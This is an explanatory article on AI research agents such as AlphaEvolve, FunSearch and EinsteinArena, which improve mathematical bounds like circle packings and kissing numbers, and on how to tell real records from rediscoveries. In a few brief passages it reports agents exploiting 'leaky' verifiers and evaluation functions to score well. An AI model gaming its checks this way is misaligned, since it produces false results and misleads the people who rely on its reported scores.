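# AI research agents and new mathematical records: telling real improvements from rediscoveries

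## What an improved bound is and what has to be shown

Many open problems in mathematics ask for the largest or smallest value that some quantity can take, such as how many equal spheres can touch a central one, or how far apart fifty points on a globe can lie. For most of these problems, mathematicians know only a range that contains the exact value, and they make progress by moving either end of it. Each end is called a bound. AI research agents are language models that write and run code, read the results and try again with little or no human help during the run. Since 2025 they have moved a fair number of these bounds, and in 2026 AI systems also began to prove famous open theorems. To judge a claim about a bound, a reader first needs to know which end of the range moved, because the two ends require different kinds of evidence.

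### Circles in a square

One problem is to place n circles in a square with sides of length 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The circles may have any size, but they must stay inside the square and must not overlap.

A reader can settle the two-circle problem on paper. Two circles of radius 0.29 fit in opposite corners with their centres about 0.594 apart, which is more than the 0.58 needed to avoid overlap. Their radii sum to 0.58, so 0.58 is a lower bound, a value that the unknown optimum provably reaches or exceeds. The bound holds whether the arrangement came from a theorem, a lucky guess or a week of computing.

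The arrangement does not rule out a better one. Ruling one out requires proving an upper bound, a value that the optimum cannot exceed, and the proof has to cover every possible arrangement. For two circles the proof is short. Let s be the sum of the radii. Each centre lies at least its own radius away from every side of the unit square, so the two centres differ by at most 1 − s both horizontally and vertically, which puts them at most √2(1 − s) apart. Circles that do not overlap have centres at least s apart, so s ≤ √2(1 − s), which gives s ≤ 2 − √2, about 0.5858. If the two corner circles grow until they touch, their radii add up to exactly this number, so the lower and upper bounds are equal and the problem is solved.

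With more circles, the gap between the two bounds soon becomes hard to close. One general argument uses area. Circles that fit inside the square without overlapping cover an area of at most 1, so π(r₁² + … + rₙ²) ≤ 1, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits a sum of numbers in terms of the sum of their squares, then gives

r₁ + … + rₙ ≤ √(n/π).

This bound holds for every n but is loose: for two circles it gives 0.798. Berthold, Kamp and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-the-Box Global Optimization for Packing Problems*, note that mathematicians have proved optimality only in some trivial cases of this problem. By default, the optimisation programs they used start with an upper bound of n/2, as if every circle could fill the square on its own, and lower it slowly. Agarwal (2026), in *A Power-Diagram Upper Bound for Twenty-Six Variable-Radius Disks in a Square*, proved a much tighter bound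 for 26 circles, a case that builders of AI agents often use as a test. That upper bound is about 2.717, but the best known arrangement reaches about 2.636, and the exact optimum was still unknown in August 2026.

Agarwal's paper contains both kinds of proof, and the one for the upper bound takes a reader much more work to check. For the lower bound, a script reads the 26 centres and radii as exact fractions and tests 429 inequalities: four per circle to confirm that it lies inside the square, and one for each of the 325 pairs of circles to confirm that they don't overlap. For the upper bound, Agarwal divided the square into 26 cells, one around each circle, used Euler's formula to limit the total number of sides the cells can have, and then worked through the ways the cells can meet the edge of the square. A program confirms the numerical comparisons the argument depends on, in 618 checks,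 but a person still has to follow the geometry.

This asymmetry explains why agents had their first notable results with constructions. A construction is an explicit mathematical object, such as a list of centres and radii, whose existence proves a bound. Any search method will do, because only the resulting object matters, and a computer can score thousands of attempts without help. In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent that rewrites programs and keeps the better ones, on 67 problems. They describe it as a tool for finding good examples, so bounds that hold for all examples need other methods.

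In problems where the aim is to make something small, a construction proves an upper bound instead of a lower one, and the lower bound needs the argument about all cases. Suppose the task is to choose a probability distribution on an interval of length 1/2 so that the density of the sum of two independent draws has the lowest possible peak. Any distribution proves that the minimum is no higher than its own peak, so the uniform distribution, whose peak is 2, gives an upper bound of 2. Before AlphaEvolve, the minimum was known to lie between 1.28 and 1.50992. Georgiev and colleagues lowered the upper bound to 1.5032, and later agents have lowered it slightly further, but these constructions cannot improve the lower bound. "Improved the lower bound" and "improved the upper bound" may therefore describe the same kind of work, and the reader has to check in each case which bound an example can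 prove.

### What a checker works with

A certificate is data that lets anyone check a bound without repeating the search that found it. For the circle problem, an exact list of centres and radii is both the construction and its certificate. The same list rounded to six decimals may be neither, because the rounded circles may overlap. An upper bound has no arrangement to check, so its certificate has to be something else, such as a table of verified inequalities that accompanies a written proof, or a whole proof in a language a computer can check.

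A verifier is the program that decides whether a submitted object is valid and what it scores. On EinsteinArena, a public platform where agents compete and cooperate on open problems, the verifier is Python code that takes a submission and returns one number (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild*, 2026). Many verifiers allow a tolerance, an amount by which a submission may break a rule, to make room for rounding errors. A tolerance can let through a false record. In the two-circle problem, a verifier that lets the circles overlap by one millionth will accept a sum about 0.0000004 above the proven maximum of 2 − √2. According to *ThetaEvolve* (2025), one open-source agent checks its circle packings to within 10⁻⁶ and another to within 10⁻⁷, while AlphaEvolve allows no overlap.

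The baseline is the earlier best value to which a new result is compared. Whoever claims the improvement chooses the baseline, and may choose badly. A record table, which is a maintained public list of best known values, offers some protection. The main one for packing circles in a square is Packomania. In *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026), a search steered by a language model improved ten Packomania entries, all between 101 and 114 circles, for $28. Packomania accepted the new packings after independent verification. Tables vary in quality, though. An older list of the same packings gives only three digits after the decimal point, so Berthold and colleagues could not tell whether some of their packings were improvements.

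### Four questions about a claim

By late 2026 AI systems had proved major open theorems. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, as the blog Computational Complexity (2026) reported a day later. On 20 November the number theorist Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. The maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library certified it the next day in the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The question now is how to judge each claim when claims arrive in bulk. On 6 October OpenAI published papers on 372 open problems at once. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted three withdrawn proofs and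 fourteen repaired ones within four days, and noted that repairs are normal at the frontier of mathematics.

Any such claim, whether it concerns a packing or a theorem, comes apart into four questions.

The object or proof behind an improved bound has to be valid. For a packing, this means that every circle lies inside the square and no two overlap. For a proof, each step must follow, and the final statement must be the one people wanted to prove. A computer can check the steps, but someone who understands both the formal statement and the original problem has to check that they match. Of OpenAI's 372 results, 42% came with a complete Lean certificate, but Leech and colleagues found that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

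An improved bound has to beat the best value known anywhere on the day of the claim, by more than the verifier's numerical tolerance. Agents on EinsteinArena raised the best score for spreading 50 points on a sphere from 0.5134719 to 0.5134721, and this gain is on the platform's list of new state-of-the-art results alongside much larger ones. To keep rounding differences from changing the leader, Bianchi and colleagues set a minimum improvement for each problem that a submission must exceed to take first place.

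A score above every earlier one is a new number, but the object behind it may be a small variation on a published one. Similarly, a theorem may follow in a few lines from an older result that specialists know under another name. People who build agents often leave this unexamined. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) reviewed the published record of 24 automated research systems, most of them for computational work outside pure mathematics. They found that 83% came with released code, but only 38% with any account of how the builders had checked for novelty. The second figure is approximate, since two readers agreed less often on novelty than on whether code was available.

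The result alone does not show who or what supplied the decisive idea, because a packing looks the same whether an agent found it unaided or a geometer described its shape in the prompt. The evidence is in the prompts, logs and participants' accounts. Alpöge has said that he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). By that account both contributed, so "AI proves" and "mathematician proves" are both incomplete. Outsiders have less evidence about most of OpenAI's October results, because the company published the prompts for only ten of them.

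The answers are largely independent. A proof checker can establish that a theorem is true while its originality is still disputed, and an agent can work entirely alone on a result that is already in a textbook.

### What a run can come to

When an agent stops and reports its best result, one of six things has happened.

- The result is invalid. The circles overlap, the proof has a gap, or the verifier missed something. Georgiev and colleagues saw AlphaEvolve exploit "leaky" verifiers, for instance ones that tested a condition only at sample points when it had to hold everywhere.
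- The result ties the record. This is the commonest outcome in the early reports: in Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the company put the share of problems on which the agent matched the best known solution at roughly 75% of more than 50, against 20% on which it did better. Equal scores need not mean equal objects. In the two-circle problem a circle of radius 1/2 that fills the square, with one of radius 0.0858 in a corner, has the same sum as two equal circles.
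- The result is a rediscovery, valid but already known in the same form or an equivalent one. Some cases are partial. AlphaEvolve produced a four-dimensional Kakeya set over a finite field (a set that contains a line in every direction) which, after a trivial change of variables, agreed with a published construction everywhere outside a three-dimensional subspace. Georgiev and colleagues had not explicitly given the agent the publication. They found this out by comparing the two constructions, which the score alone would not have shown.
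- The result improves on an outdated record. In the Erdős minimum overlap problem, where lower is better, the best score on EinsteinArena in May 2026 was 0.380871, and a separate system called SimpleTES had since reached 0.380868. An agent that scored 0.380870 would have beaten the platform's best and still have trailed the real record.
- The result is a real improvement, but ordinary software finds it too. AlphaEvolve set a record of 2.93794 for 32 circles in a square. Berthold and colleagues wrote the problem down in its textbook form, gave it to two general-purpose optimisation programs and got 2.93957, with typical runs of a little over four hours. The agent's packing was valid and was a record when it appeared. It is weak evidence, though, that the problem needed an agent.
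- The result is new: valid, better than anything known, and out of reach of the standard tools that people have tried. The strongest candidate among the constructions is the kissing number in 11 dimensions, the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central one. Agents on EinsteinArena raised the lower bound from 593, which AlphaEvolve had reached a year before, to 604. Bianchi and colleagues give exact kissing numbers only for dimensions 1, 2, 3, 4, 8 and 24, so 604 is still a lower bound and a larger arrangement may exist.

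## How AI agents search for better constructions

People used computers to search for better constructions long before language models could write code. The simplest method is local search. When packing circles in a square, for example, a program starts with a random arrangement, nudges one circle, keeps the change if the sum of the radii goes up, and repeats until no nudge helps. Each step takes very little compute, but the search often stops at such an arrangement even though a very different one would be better.

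AlphaEvolve and many later agents also work by gradual improvement, but they change a program that produces arrangements rather than the arrangements themselves. A language model rewrites the program, a verifier scores what the new version produces, and a better score makes that version more likely to be used as a starting point later.

### One round of AlphaEvolve

Before a run, a person writes a starting program and an evaluation function, which turns a program's output into one or more numbers. Special comments in the code mark the parts that the language model may rewrite. The starting program has to run, but it can be as simple as a function that returns a constant. The software then repeats five steps, which Google DeepMind described in its 2025 paper on the system.

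1. It draws a parent program from a database of earlier programs, along with a few others that serve as examples.
2. It builds a prompt from these programs, their scores and any background the user has supplied, such as equations or a relevant paper.
3. A language model replies with edits. Each edit quotes a passage of the parent's code and gives the text that should replace it.
4. The software applies the edits and runs the new program, first on easy tests and then, if it does well enough, on harder ones.
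5. It stores the new program in the database with its scores, so that later rounds can draw on it.

Many rounds run at once, so one slow evaluation doesn't hold up the rest. In 2025 two Gemini models generated the edits. The faster model supplied many ideas, and the slower, stronger one occasionally supplied a better one.

AlphaEvolve's database borrows from two older techniques to keep its programs varied, because a database that kept only the top scorers would soon fill with near copies of one program. One technique divides the programs into "islands", separate populations that evolve side by side and occasionally exchange members. The other, MAP-Elites, keeps the best program of each kind, so an unusual program can survive with a middling score.

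The edits can be extensive. For matrix multiplication, the models started from a standard program that uses gradient descent to adjust numbers until they describe a valid multiplication scheme. Over 15 successive edits, the models changed the program's optimiser, its starting values and the quantity it minimises, adding random noise and a penalty that pushed the numbers towards whole and half values. Programs evolved this way found a scheme that multiplies two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best scheme for such matrices that also works recursively on larger ones dated from 1969 and needed 49.

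The language model can be wrong most of the time without doing much harm, because a bad edit scores badly and later rounds pass it over. This protection is only as good as the verifier. The score also has to reward partial progress, or the search has nothing to guide it toward a solution. One of the problems Georgiev and colleagues studied asks for cylinders that all touch one another. They used a score based on distances instead of counting the touching cylinders, because the count gives no credit for cylinders that almost touch. This made the search faster and more successful.

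### FunSearch, the 2023 ancestor

The loop first produced new mathematics in FunSearch, an earlier Google DeepMind system. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) tried it on the cap set problem in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. The problem uses a grid with three positions along each of n axes, where a line that leaves one side comes back in on the other. A cap set is a set of grid points with no three in a line, and the problem is to find the largest one. In two dimensions, the largest has four points. Mathematicians know the exact maximum only up to dimension six.

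In FunSearch, people wrote most of the program, and the model wrote one short function inside it. The fixed part built a cap set greedily, going through the grid points in the order ranked by the model's function and adding every point that did not complete a line. Each prompt contained two earlier versions of the function, the worse one first, followed by the header of a third version for the model to complete. The software kept the programs in separate groups called islands. Every four hours it discarded the programs on the worse half of the islands and restarted each of those islands with a good program from a surviving island.

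Getting results this way took about a million samples from the model, and success depended partly on luck. In eight dimensions, 4 of 140 runs found a cap set of 512 points, larger than any known before.

The winning functions were short enough to read, which helped the researchers with a related problem about how fast cap sets grow with dimension. A first function raised the lower bound on the growth rate from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers noticed that it treated the twelve coordinates as four groups of three and that the resulting object had a matching symmetry. When they restricted the search to objects with that kind of symmetry, the bound rose to 2.2202.

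AlphaEvolve uses the same loop as FunSearch, but with longer programs and evaluations. FunSearch evolved 10 to 20 lines of Python, and each evaluation had to finish within about 20 minutes on one processor. AlphaEvolve evolves files of several hundred lines in any programming language, and an evaluation can run for hours on many machines. It needs thousands of samples, where FunSearch needed millions. Larger models did not help FunSearch, but they do help AlphaEvolve, probably because its long programs and detailed prompts contain more to understand.

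### Search mode

A FunSearch program outputs a construction directly. This suits orderly objects, which have short descriptions, but the best packing of 26 unequal circles may not have one.

A call to a language model is also far slower and far more expensive than checking a packing, which takes a tiny fraction of a second. While the model writes one program that outputs one packing, ordinary local search can try an enormous number of packings. When constructions can be scored this quickly, an agent that evolves them directly would do worse than local search.

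In search mode, the agent evolves programs that search for constructions. The evaluator gives each program the best construction found so far and a fixed amount of time to improve on it, 100 seconds in the example of Georgiev and colleagues and 1,000 in Google DeepMind's. The program's score is the score of the best construction it produces. A program that tests 10,000 arrangements a second can test a million in 100 seconds, all from one piece of generated code. The faster candidates can be scored, the more of them the agent can test per call to the model.

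Early in a run, routines that search broadly make the largest gains. Later, when the best object is already good, routines that make fine adjustments gain the most. A record therefore usually comes from a series of routines, each starting from the previous one's result.

The last program in the chain may only polish a construction that earlier programs found, so someone checking a record can fail to reproduce it by running that program from a random start, even when the result is sound. The code also explains little about the object, whereas FunSearch's code could reveal a symmetry.

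Passing the best object from one program to the next also helps when evaluation is slow. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) applies the agent to the exponent that describes how the number of arithmetic operations needed to multiply large matrices grows with their size. Each evolved program ran for about five hours on one graphics processor, and results were better when each program started from the best point its parent had reached.

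### Generalizer mode

Search mode produces one object for one size. In generalizer mode, the program must produce a construction for every size the evaluator tests. Its score combines these results, so a trick that works only for n = 11 adds little.

Georgiev and colleagues used this mode for Kakeya sets over finite fields, where the aim is to find the smallest set containing a line in every direction. The evaluator ran each program on many large primes p and averaged the scaled sizes of the sets. In three dimensions, one program gave a set of at most p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8 points for each of the infinitely many primes p that are one more than a multiple of 4. This is a small improvement on the best earlier bound, which had the same two leading terms and an unspecified error proportional to p.

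A score can't prove a claim about infinitely many primes, so this mode also needs a proof. The researchers gave the program to Deep Think, another Google DeepMind system, which derived the formula and a proof. They compared the formula with the actual sizes for several primes, and a third system, AlphaProof, translated the proof into Lean. In four dimensions, the proof involved elliptic curves and was too hard for AlphaProof. There was also no exact formula to compare with the counts, so the researchers checked the argument by hand.

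They also found that programs generalised better when the agent was shown the best known solutions only for small n, which seemed to push it to look for a pattern.

### What the tallies and ablations show

Google DeepMind's May 2025 tally, in which AlphaEvolve beat the record on 20% of the problems, counts every improvement equally, though their sizes vary widely. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) lists old and new bounds for a selection of these problems. On a question about sums and differences of finite sets, AlphaEvolve raised the bound from 1.14465 to 1.1584, a gain of 1.2%. On the Erdős minimum overlap problem, it lowered the bound from 0.380927 to 0.380924, a change of less than a thousandth of one percent. AlphaEvolve started from simple or random constructions, so even matching an existing record took some search.

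In a November 2025 study of 67 problems, Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve found the best known solution again in most cases and a better one in several, though they give no percentages. They also describe the failures, including problems they tried only briefly, so the study is a better guide to what to expect than a list of records. The choice of problems still favours the method, because most of them could be restated as a search for an object with a good score. Setting up a problem took a few hours on average. The researchers think AlphaEvolve does well when progress needs a combination of standard ideas that nobody has had time to find, and is probably the wrong tool when it needs a new insight.

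An ablation removes one part of a system to see how much worse it does. Google DeepMind ran ablations of its system on matrix multiplication and kissing numbers. The system did clearly worse when the researchers removed the background from the prompt, and when they gave the model the same starting program every time instead of its own earlier successes. On matrix multiplication, it also did worse when it used only a small model or could change just one function.

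Georgiev and colleagues measured the effect of computing power and model size on the autocorrelation problem, which concerns the peak density of a sum of two draws. They averaged over 100 runs with 2 parallel threads, 40 with 5, 20 with 10 and 10 with 20. The data were noisy, but runs with 20 threads passed the published bound much sooner than runs with 2. The 20-thread runs also used more calls to the model in total, so a researcher who can wait will pay less with fewer threads.

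One of the two models compared cost about 15 times less per input token and 30 times less per output token than the other, but it needed about twice as many calls. If the calls were of similar length, the cheaper model reached the same point for between a seventh and a fifteenth of the price, and beating the published bound cost a few dollars in total. On a harder problem, about Nikodym sets, which are close relatives of Kakeya sets, the cheaper model never found the most elaborate constructions. Runs that used only the expensive model sometimes did worse than runs that used both, perhaps because a weaker model makes more varied suggestions.

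Evidence is mixed on how much the evolutionary machinery itself contributes. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open reimplementation, offers some support for it. With an open model of 30 billion parameters, a naive baseline needed more than twice as many evaluations as the full method to reach the same result for 26 circles, and only the full method beat AlphaEvolve's figure for 32 circles. *Simple Baselines*, which reports tests on nine of AlphaEvolve's problems, suggests instead that simple methods can compete with the evolutionary approach.

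These findings conflict less than they seem to. In Google DeepMind's ablation, the version without evolution could not build on anything it had found. Its poor performance is good evidence that a search has to build on earlier results, but little evidence that doing so requires islands and a population of programs. A simpler method that also builds on its best results may do as well.

Theorem proving offers similar evidence. In 2023, Romera-Paredes and colleagues ruled out using FunSearch for proofs because they saw no way to score an unfinished one. Lean eases this difficulty because its error messages show an agent where a proof breaks. AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system, uses this feedback, and its fullest version also uses evolution to coordinate several sub-agents. According to the Chinese news report *“深度思维”AI系统探索科研级数学问题* (张, 2026), the system solved 9 of the 353 open Erdős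 problems it attempted. The most basic version, little more than a commercial language model with Lean, solved the same nine but needed more computing on the harder ones.

### Fewer and longer runs

In AlphaEvolve, the language model makes one set of edits per call, without access to the whole run. By 2026, general coding agents could work for hours unaided, testing and correcting their own programs, and several groups based their searches on them.

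*EurekAgent* (Xin, Siow and colleagues, 2026) allowed at most five rounds for the 26-circle problem. In each round, one agent session spent up to 20 minutes proposing ideas, then up to three others each worked on one idea for up to two hours. The whole search therefore took at most 15 of these longer sessions, and the model calls cost less than $11.

This design keeps parts of AlphaEvolve's loop. A verifier still scores every submission, and the software ranks all the valid ones so that the next round can study the best. Sessions in the same round cannot see each other's work, which serves the same purpose as AlphaEvolve's islands. The agents decide what to read and change, replacing AlphaEvolve's fixed procedure for picking parents and building prompts. The agents cannot read or alter the verifier's code and can only send it submissions.

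EurekAgent packed 26 circles with radii summing to 2.635999, compared with 2.635983 for the best packing reported by others. Its verifier allowed circles to overlap by one millionth, so adding half a millionth to each radius would pass and raise the sum by 0.000013. The tolerance could therefore account for most of the 0.000016 lead. The sessions that proposed packings could also search the web for published solutions, so a good score from EurekAgent does not show that the agents found the packing independently.

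In *ScienceFlow* (2026), a team at Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab gave two parallel workers 12 hours per problem. Each worker saves its entire workspace, including code, files and results, whenever it has a result to score. From time to time it decides whether to continue or return to a saved state and try another direction. The archive of saved states replaces the population of programs.

The team also ran OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, for 500 iterations with one of the same language models. For 26 circles, OpenEvolve reached 2.634419 and ScienceFlow 2.635983. For 16 points in the plane, where the aim is to minimize the ratio of the largest distance to the smallest, OpenEvolve reached 3.6587 and ScienceFlow 3.5902. The budgets were not equal, so the gap cannot be attributed to the design alone. A better-controlled test compared versions of ScienceFlow on 22 machine-learning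 competitions. Removing the mechanism for returning to saved states lowered the share of competitions in which it won a medal from 80% to 67%. Nobody has published the same test on mathematical constructions.

Other designs keep the population and strengthen a different part. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) replaces the single edit with a full coding agent and uses a second agent to reject programs that exploit the evaluation function. *ThetaEvolve* trains its language model during the search, using the score as the reward. With a model of only eight billion parameters, it reached 2.635983 for 26 circles, compared with 2.635863 for AlphaEvolve in 2025. Training requires additional computing, which a system built on a commercial model avoids.

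### Many agents on one platform

EinsteinArena distributes the loop across different people's agents. Bianchi and colleagues opened it on 19 March 2026 with problems taken from AlphaEvolve's list. Anyone's agent can download the verifier, the best submissions and the discussion threads, work on its own machine and submit any improvement it finds. By May the agents had set 11 new records on the 15 problems then listed, often by refining one another's submissions.

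A verifier still checks submissions and the best are still selected, but each agent, rather than a central program, chooses which construction to start from. The platform stores only submissions that improve on an agent's own best, so failed attempts can be recorded only in the discussion threads. Agents can also use the threads to describe what a score can't show, such as a construction that is not yet valid but looks promising.

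Because the platform is open, no one can work out how much computing and human help went into a record. The platform does not collect information on who runs an agent, and the work happens on private machines. When several agents have contributed, no single log covers how they reached the result. A run of AlphaEvolve or EurekAgent is easier to audit in this respect.

### Learning to build the object

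PackingStar searches for arrangements of touching spheres without evolving code. *Finding Kissing Numbers with Game-theoretic Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Tao and colleagues, 2025) describes an arrangement by a table that lists the cosine of the angle between each pair of outer spheres, as seen from the centre. Spheres of equal size do not overlap as long as no cosine exceeds 1/2. For six coins lying flat around a seventh, the cosines are 1/2, −1/2 and −1. A table that also meets certain algebraic conditions can always be turned back into an arrangement in the chosen dimension.

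Two neural networks play a cooperative game on this table. One adds a sphere by filling in a new row and column of cosines. The other examines the whole table and removes rows that seem to limit its size. Both receive the same reward, the size of the final table, and learn from it over many games. The software then breaks finished tables into pieces and starts new games from those pieces, much as search mode passes on its best object.

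PackingStar improved 15 bounds on kissing numbers and related quantities, but it is less general than AlphaEvolve. The players in its game choose the cosines of the angles between spheres from a short list fixed beforehand, such as −1, −1/2, −1/4, 0, 1/4 and 1/2 in 13 dimensions, so they cannot find an arrangement that needs any other angle. AlphaEvolve can move from circles to Kakeya sets with a few hours of preparation, while using PackingStar on a different kind of problem would require somebody to design a new game.

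## Packing circles and spreading points

Nearly everyone who builds a search agent tries it on circles in a square, so this problem has a long trail of records and good evidence of where the gains came from. Circle i has its centre at (xᵢ, yᵢ) and radius rᵢ, and the task is to make

r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ

as large as possible. Every circle has to satisfy rᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ 1 − rᵢ and rᵢ ≤ yᵢ ≤ 1 − rᵢ, which keeps it inside the square, and every pair has to satisfy

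(xᵢ − xⱼ)² + (yᵢ − yⱼ)² ≥ (rᵢ + rⱼ)²,

which keeps the two circles from overlapping. A common variant allows any rectangle of perimeter 4. If its shorter side is a, the other is 2 − a, and the search chooses a along with the circles. The square is the case a = 1, so the best rectangle is always at least as good as the square.

A second popular problem is to spread n points as evenly as possible. Evenness is measured by dividing the largest distance between any two points by the smallest, and a lower ratio is better. Three points at the corners of an equilateral triangle have a ratio of 1, the lowest possible. For four points in a plane, the lowest possible ratio is √2, which a square achieves. Some three of the points always form an angle of at least 90 degrees, and the side opposite that angle is at least √2 times the shorter of the other two. Bateman and Erdős found the best arrangements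 for up to seven points in the plane, according to Berthold, Kamp and colleagues in *Global Optimization for Combinatorial Geometry Problems Revisited in the Era of LLMs* (2026). Agents usually work on 16 points in the plane or 14 in space, and the figures below are squares of the ratio.

Three related problems also appear on most lists. The Heilbronn problem places n points in a triangle of area 1 to make the smallest triangle formed by any three of them as large as possible. The Tammes problem places n points on a sphere of radius 1 to make the smallest distance between any two as large as possible. The Thomson problem uses the same sphere and minimises the sum of 1/|pᵢ − pⱼ| over all pairs, which is the energy of n electrons that repel one another. Bianchi and colleagues report that by May 2026, agents on EinsteinArena had not improved on 0.03652989 for 11 Heilbronn points or 37147.29442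 for 282 Thomson points, and had gained 0.0000002 for 50 Tammes points.

### Four records since 2011

Around 2011 David Cantrell posted circle packings for every n up to 100 on the internet forum sci.math. Google DeepMind's 2025 paper on AlphaEvolve took 2.634 as the earlier best for 26 circles and 2.936 for 32. AlphaEvolve raised these to 2.635863 and 2.93794.

The 26-circle record then improved twice more. In July 2025 Yiping Wang ran OpenEvolve on its own circle example and got 2.635977 with a mirror-symmetric packing. Later that year other agents reached 2.635983 with a packing that has no symmetry, and nobody has beaten it since. Eckard Specht's Packomania page *The best known packings of variable-sized circles in a square* lists it at 2.635983084918. The Huawei system *ScienceFlow* reached 2.6359830849 in August 2026, which is 0.0000000075 above ThetaEvolve's result of the year before.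 Its developers call the two a near tie. In November the agents in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) tied the record again.

The contacts in the packing explain why so many searches end on the same digits. Each circle has three unknowns, two for its centre and one for its radius, so 26 circles have 78. In Specht's listing the packing also has 78 contacts, counting circles that touch each other and circles that touch a side. Each contact gives one equation. Once a search has found which circles touch, the equations fix the packing, and a competent numerical routine can compute it to any precision. Differences in the eighth decimal therefore come from computing the same packing more or less precisely. A better value now needs a different pattern of contacts, and Agarwal proved that no pattern can raise the value by more than about 3.1%.

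The number is more settled than who should get credit for it. Specht first listed it on 27 July 2026 as a find of his own program. On 1 August he reassigned it to Haowei Lin, who had published two weeks earlier and had pointed to 2025 work by Jonathan Viquerat. Bianchi and colleagues attribute the same figure to AlphaEvolve.

The decisive step for 32 circles came in January 2026, when Berthold and colleagues reached 2.93957 using software without a language model. They also lowered both point records in the same paper. The table lists the steps.

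| Date and source | 26 circles, sum of radii | 32 circles, sum of radii | 16 points in the plane, squared ratio | 14 points in space, squared ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before May 2025 | 2.634 | 2.936 | 12.890 | 4.168 |
| May 2025, AlphaEvolve | 2.635863 | 2.93794 | 12.889266 | 4.16585 |
| July 2025, Yiping Wang | 2.635977 | – | – | – |
| 2025, ThetaEvolve | 2.635983077 | – | – | – |
| January 2026, Berthold and colleagues | – | 2.93957 | 12.88924 | 4.16578 |
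| May 2026, agents on EinsteinArena | no gain | – | 12.889230 | – |
| August 2026, Packomania | 2.635983084918 | 2.939572771205 | – | – |
| August 2026, *ScienceFlow* | 2.6359830849 | – | 12.8892299 | – |
| November 2026, *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* | 2.635983085 | 2.939572771 | – | – |

None of the four has changed by much more than 0.1% since the human values. The squared value of the 16-point ratio has fallen by only 0.00004, or about 0.0003%, since AlphaEvolve. Berthold and colleagues rounded their figure up at the fifth decimal place, so the later entries in that column may describe the same arrangement as theirs.

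### The same problems in a general solver

Berthold and colleagues used two general-purpose programs, FICO's commercial Xpress and the open-source SCIP, without changing the internals of either.

Such a program looks for good arrangements, often by improving rough ones, while also trying to prove that nothing better exists. For the proof, it divides the possible positions and radii into regions. Within each region it replaces the constraints with simpler ones that still allow everything the originals allow, and the simpler problem gives a limit on how good any arrangement in that region can be. It discards regions whose limit is below the best arrangement found so far and subdivides the rest. This produces a proof on small problems but comes nowhere near one with 32 circles, where the simple area bound √(32/π) is still 8.57% above the solvers' 2.93957. Like an agent's result, that number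 is therefore a lower bound proved by a construction.

The point problem needed a small trick first. As it stands, the quantity to minimise is a ratio of a maximum to a minimum, which is an unpleasant thing to hand to a solver. But the ratio doesn't change when the whole arrangement grows or shrinks, since both distances change by the same factor. Every arrangement therefore has a scaled copy in which the smallest distance is exactly 1, and for that copy the ratio is simply the largest distance. The task becomes: minimise T, subject to

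1 ≤ |pᵢ − pⱼ|² ≤ T for every pair of points.

This formulation removes the division and minimises a single variable, T. It doesn't need a constraint that some pair is at distance exactly 1, because an optimal solution always has such a pair. If all pairs were further apart, shrinking the arrangement would lower T. T is the squared ratio because working with squared distances avoids square roots. For 16 points in the plane, the model has 33 unknowns (32 coordinates and T) and 240 main inequalities, two for each of the 120 pairs.

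One can equally fix the largest distance at 1 and maximise the smallest. Berthold and colleagues tried both versions and found the first slightly better. It gave 12.88924 for 16 points against AlphaEvolve's 12.88927, and 4.16578 for 14 points in space against 4.16585. It also improved three records in the plane that came from people and conventional software, for 21 points (17.77499, from 17.776), 22 points (19.05398, from 19.055) and 29 points (25.92460, from 25.929). In rectangles of perimeter 4, the circle model reached 2.63930 for 26 circles and 2.69015 for 27, against values listed to only three decimals, 2.638 and 2.687. The rectangles in these solutions are almost square. Berthold and colleagues checked every solution with the validation code published by AlphaEvolve's developers.

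Within its range, this comparison seriously weakens any claim that these particular records needed an agent. Two of the five authors work for FICO and so have a reason to show such solvers at their best, but their models and solutions are public, and anyone can check a packing. The choice of problems is a bigger limitation. All three can be written as compact formulas with a fixed and modest number of unknowns, which a solver of this kind requires. It could not have taken on the Kakeya construction, which has to work for infinitely many primes. People also did part of the work by removing the ratio and squaring the distances.

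The two approaches also overlap, because the program OpenEvolve produced for the circle problem works like a smaller version of the solver. Berthold and colleagues point out that its language model settled on a program that states the packing as a constrained optimisation problem and calls a standard routine from SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing.

Berthold and colleagues extended the work in May 2026, with the same circle results but a more careful search. Typical runs began with 5,000 seconds of local searches from random starting points, followed by up to 10,000 seconds of global search. The team then recomputed each packing in high precision so that no circles overlapped even slightly. They also added the area inequality r₁² + … + rₙ² ≤ 1/π to the model. It is redundant because non-overlapping circles already satisfy it, but it is the only constraint that involves more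 than two circles at a time, and the solvers found better packings with it.

The new shapes in that paper had been studied much less than circles in a square. For nine unit circles in an ellipse of minimum area, the area fell from 12.403π to 12.2708π, about 1.1%, and for fifteen circles it fell by 0.3%. Both are different arrangements from the old ones, on a list whose last reported improvement dated from 2007. Among packings of regular polygons inside a larger regular polygon, 22 sizes improved. The largest gain was 1.9%, for 14 triangles in a pentagon, where the earlier value dated from 2012. For 12 hexagons in a hexagon, where AlphaEvolve had set the record in 2025, the gain was 0.007%. The same kind of software produced both gains, so the difference between them largely reflects how thoroughly each problem had already been searched.

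### Ten records for $28

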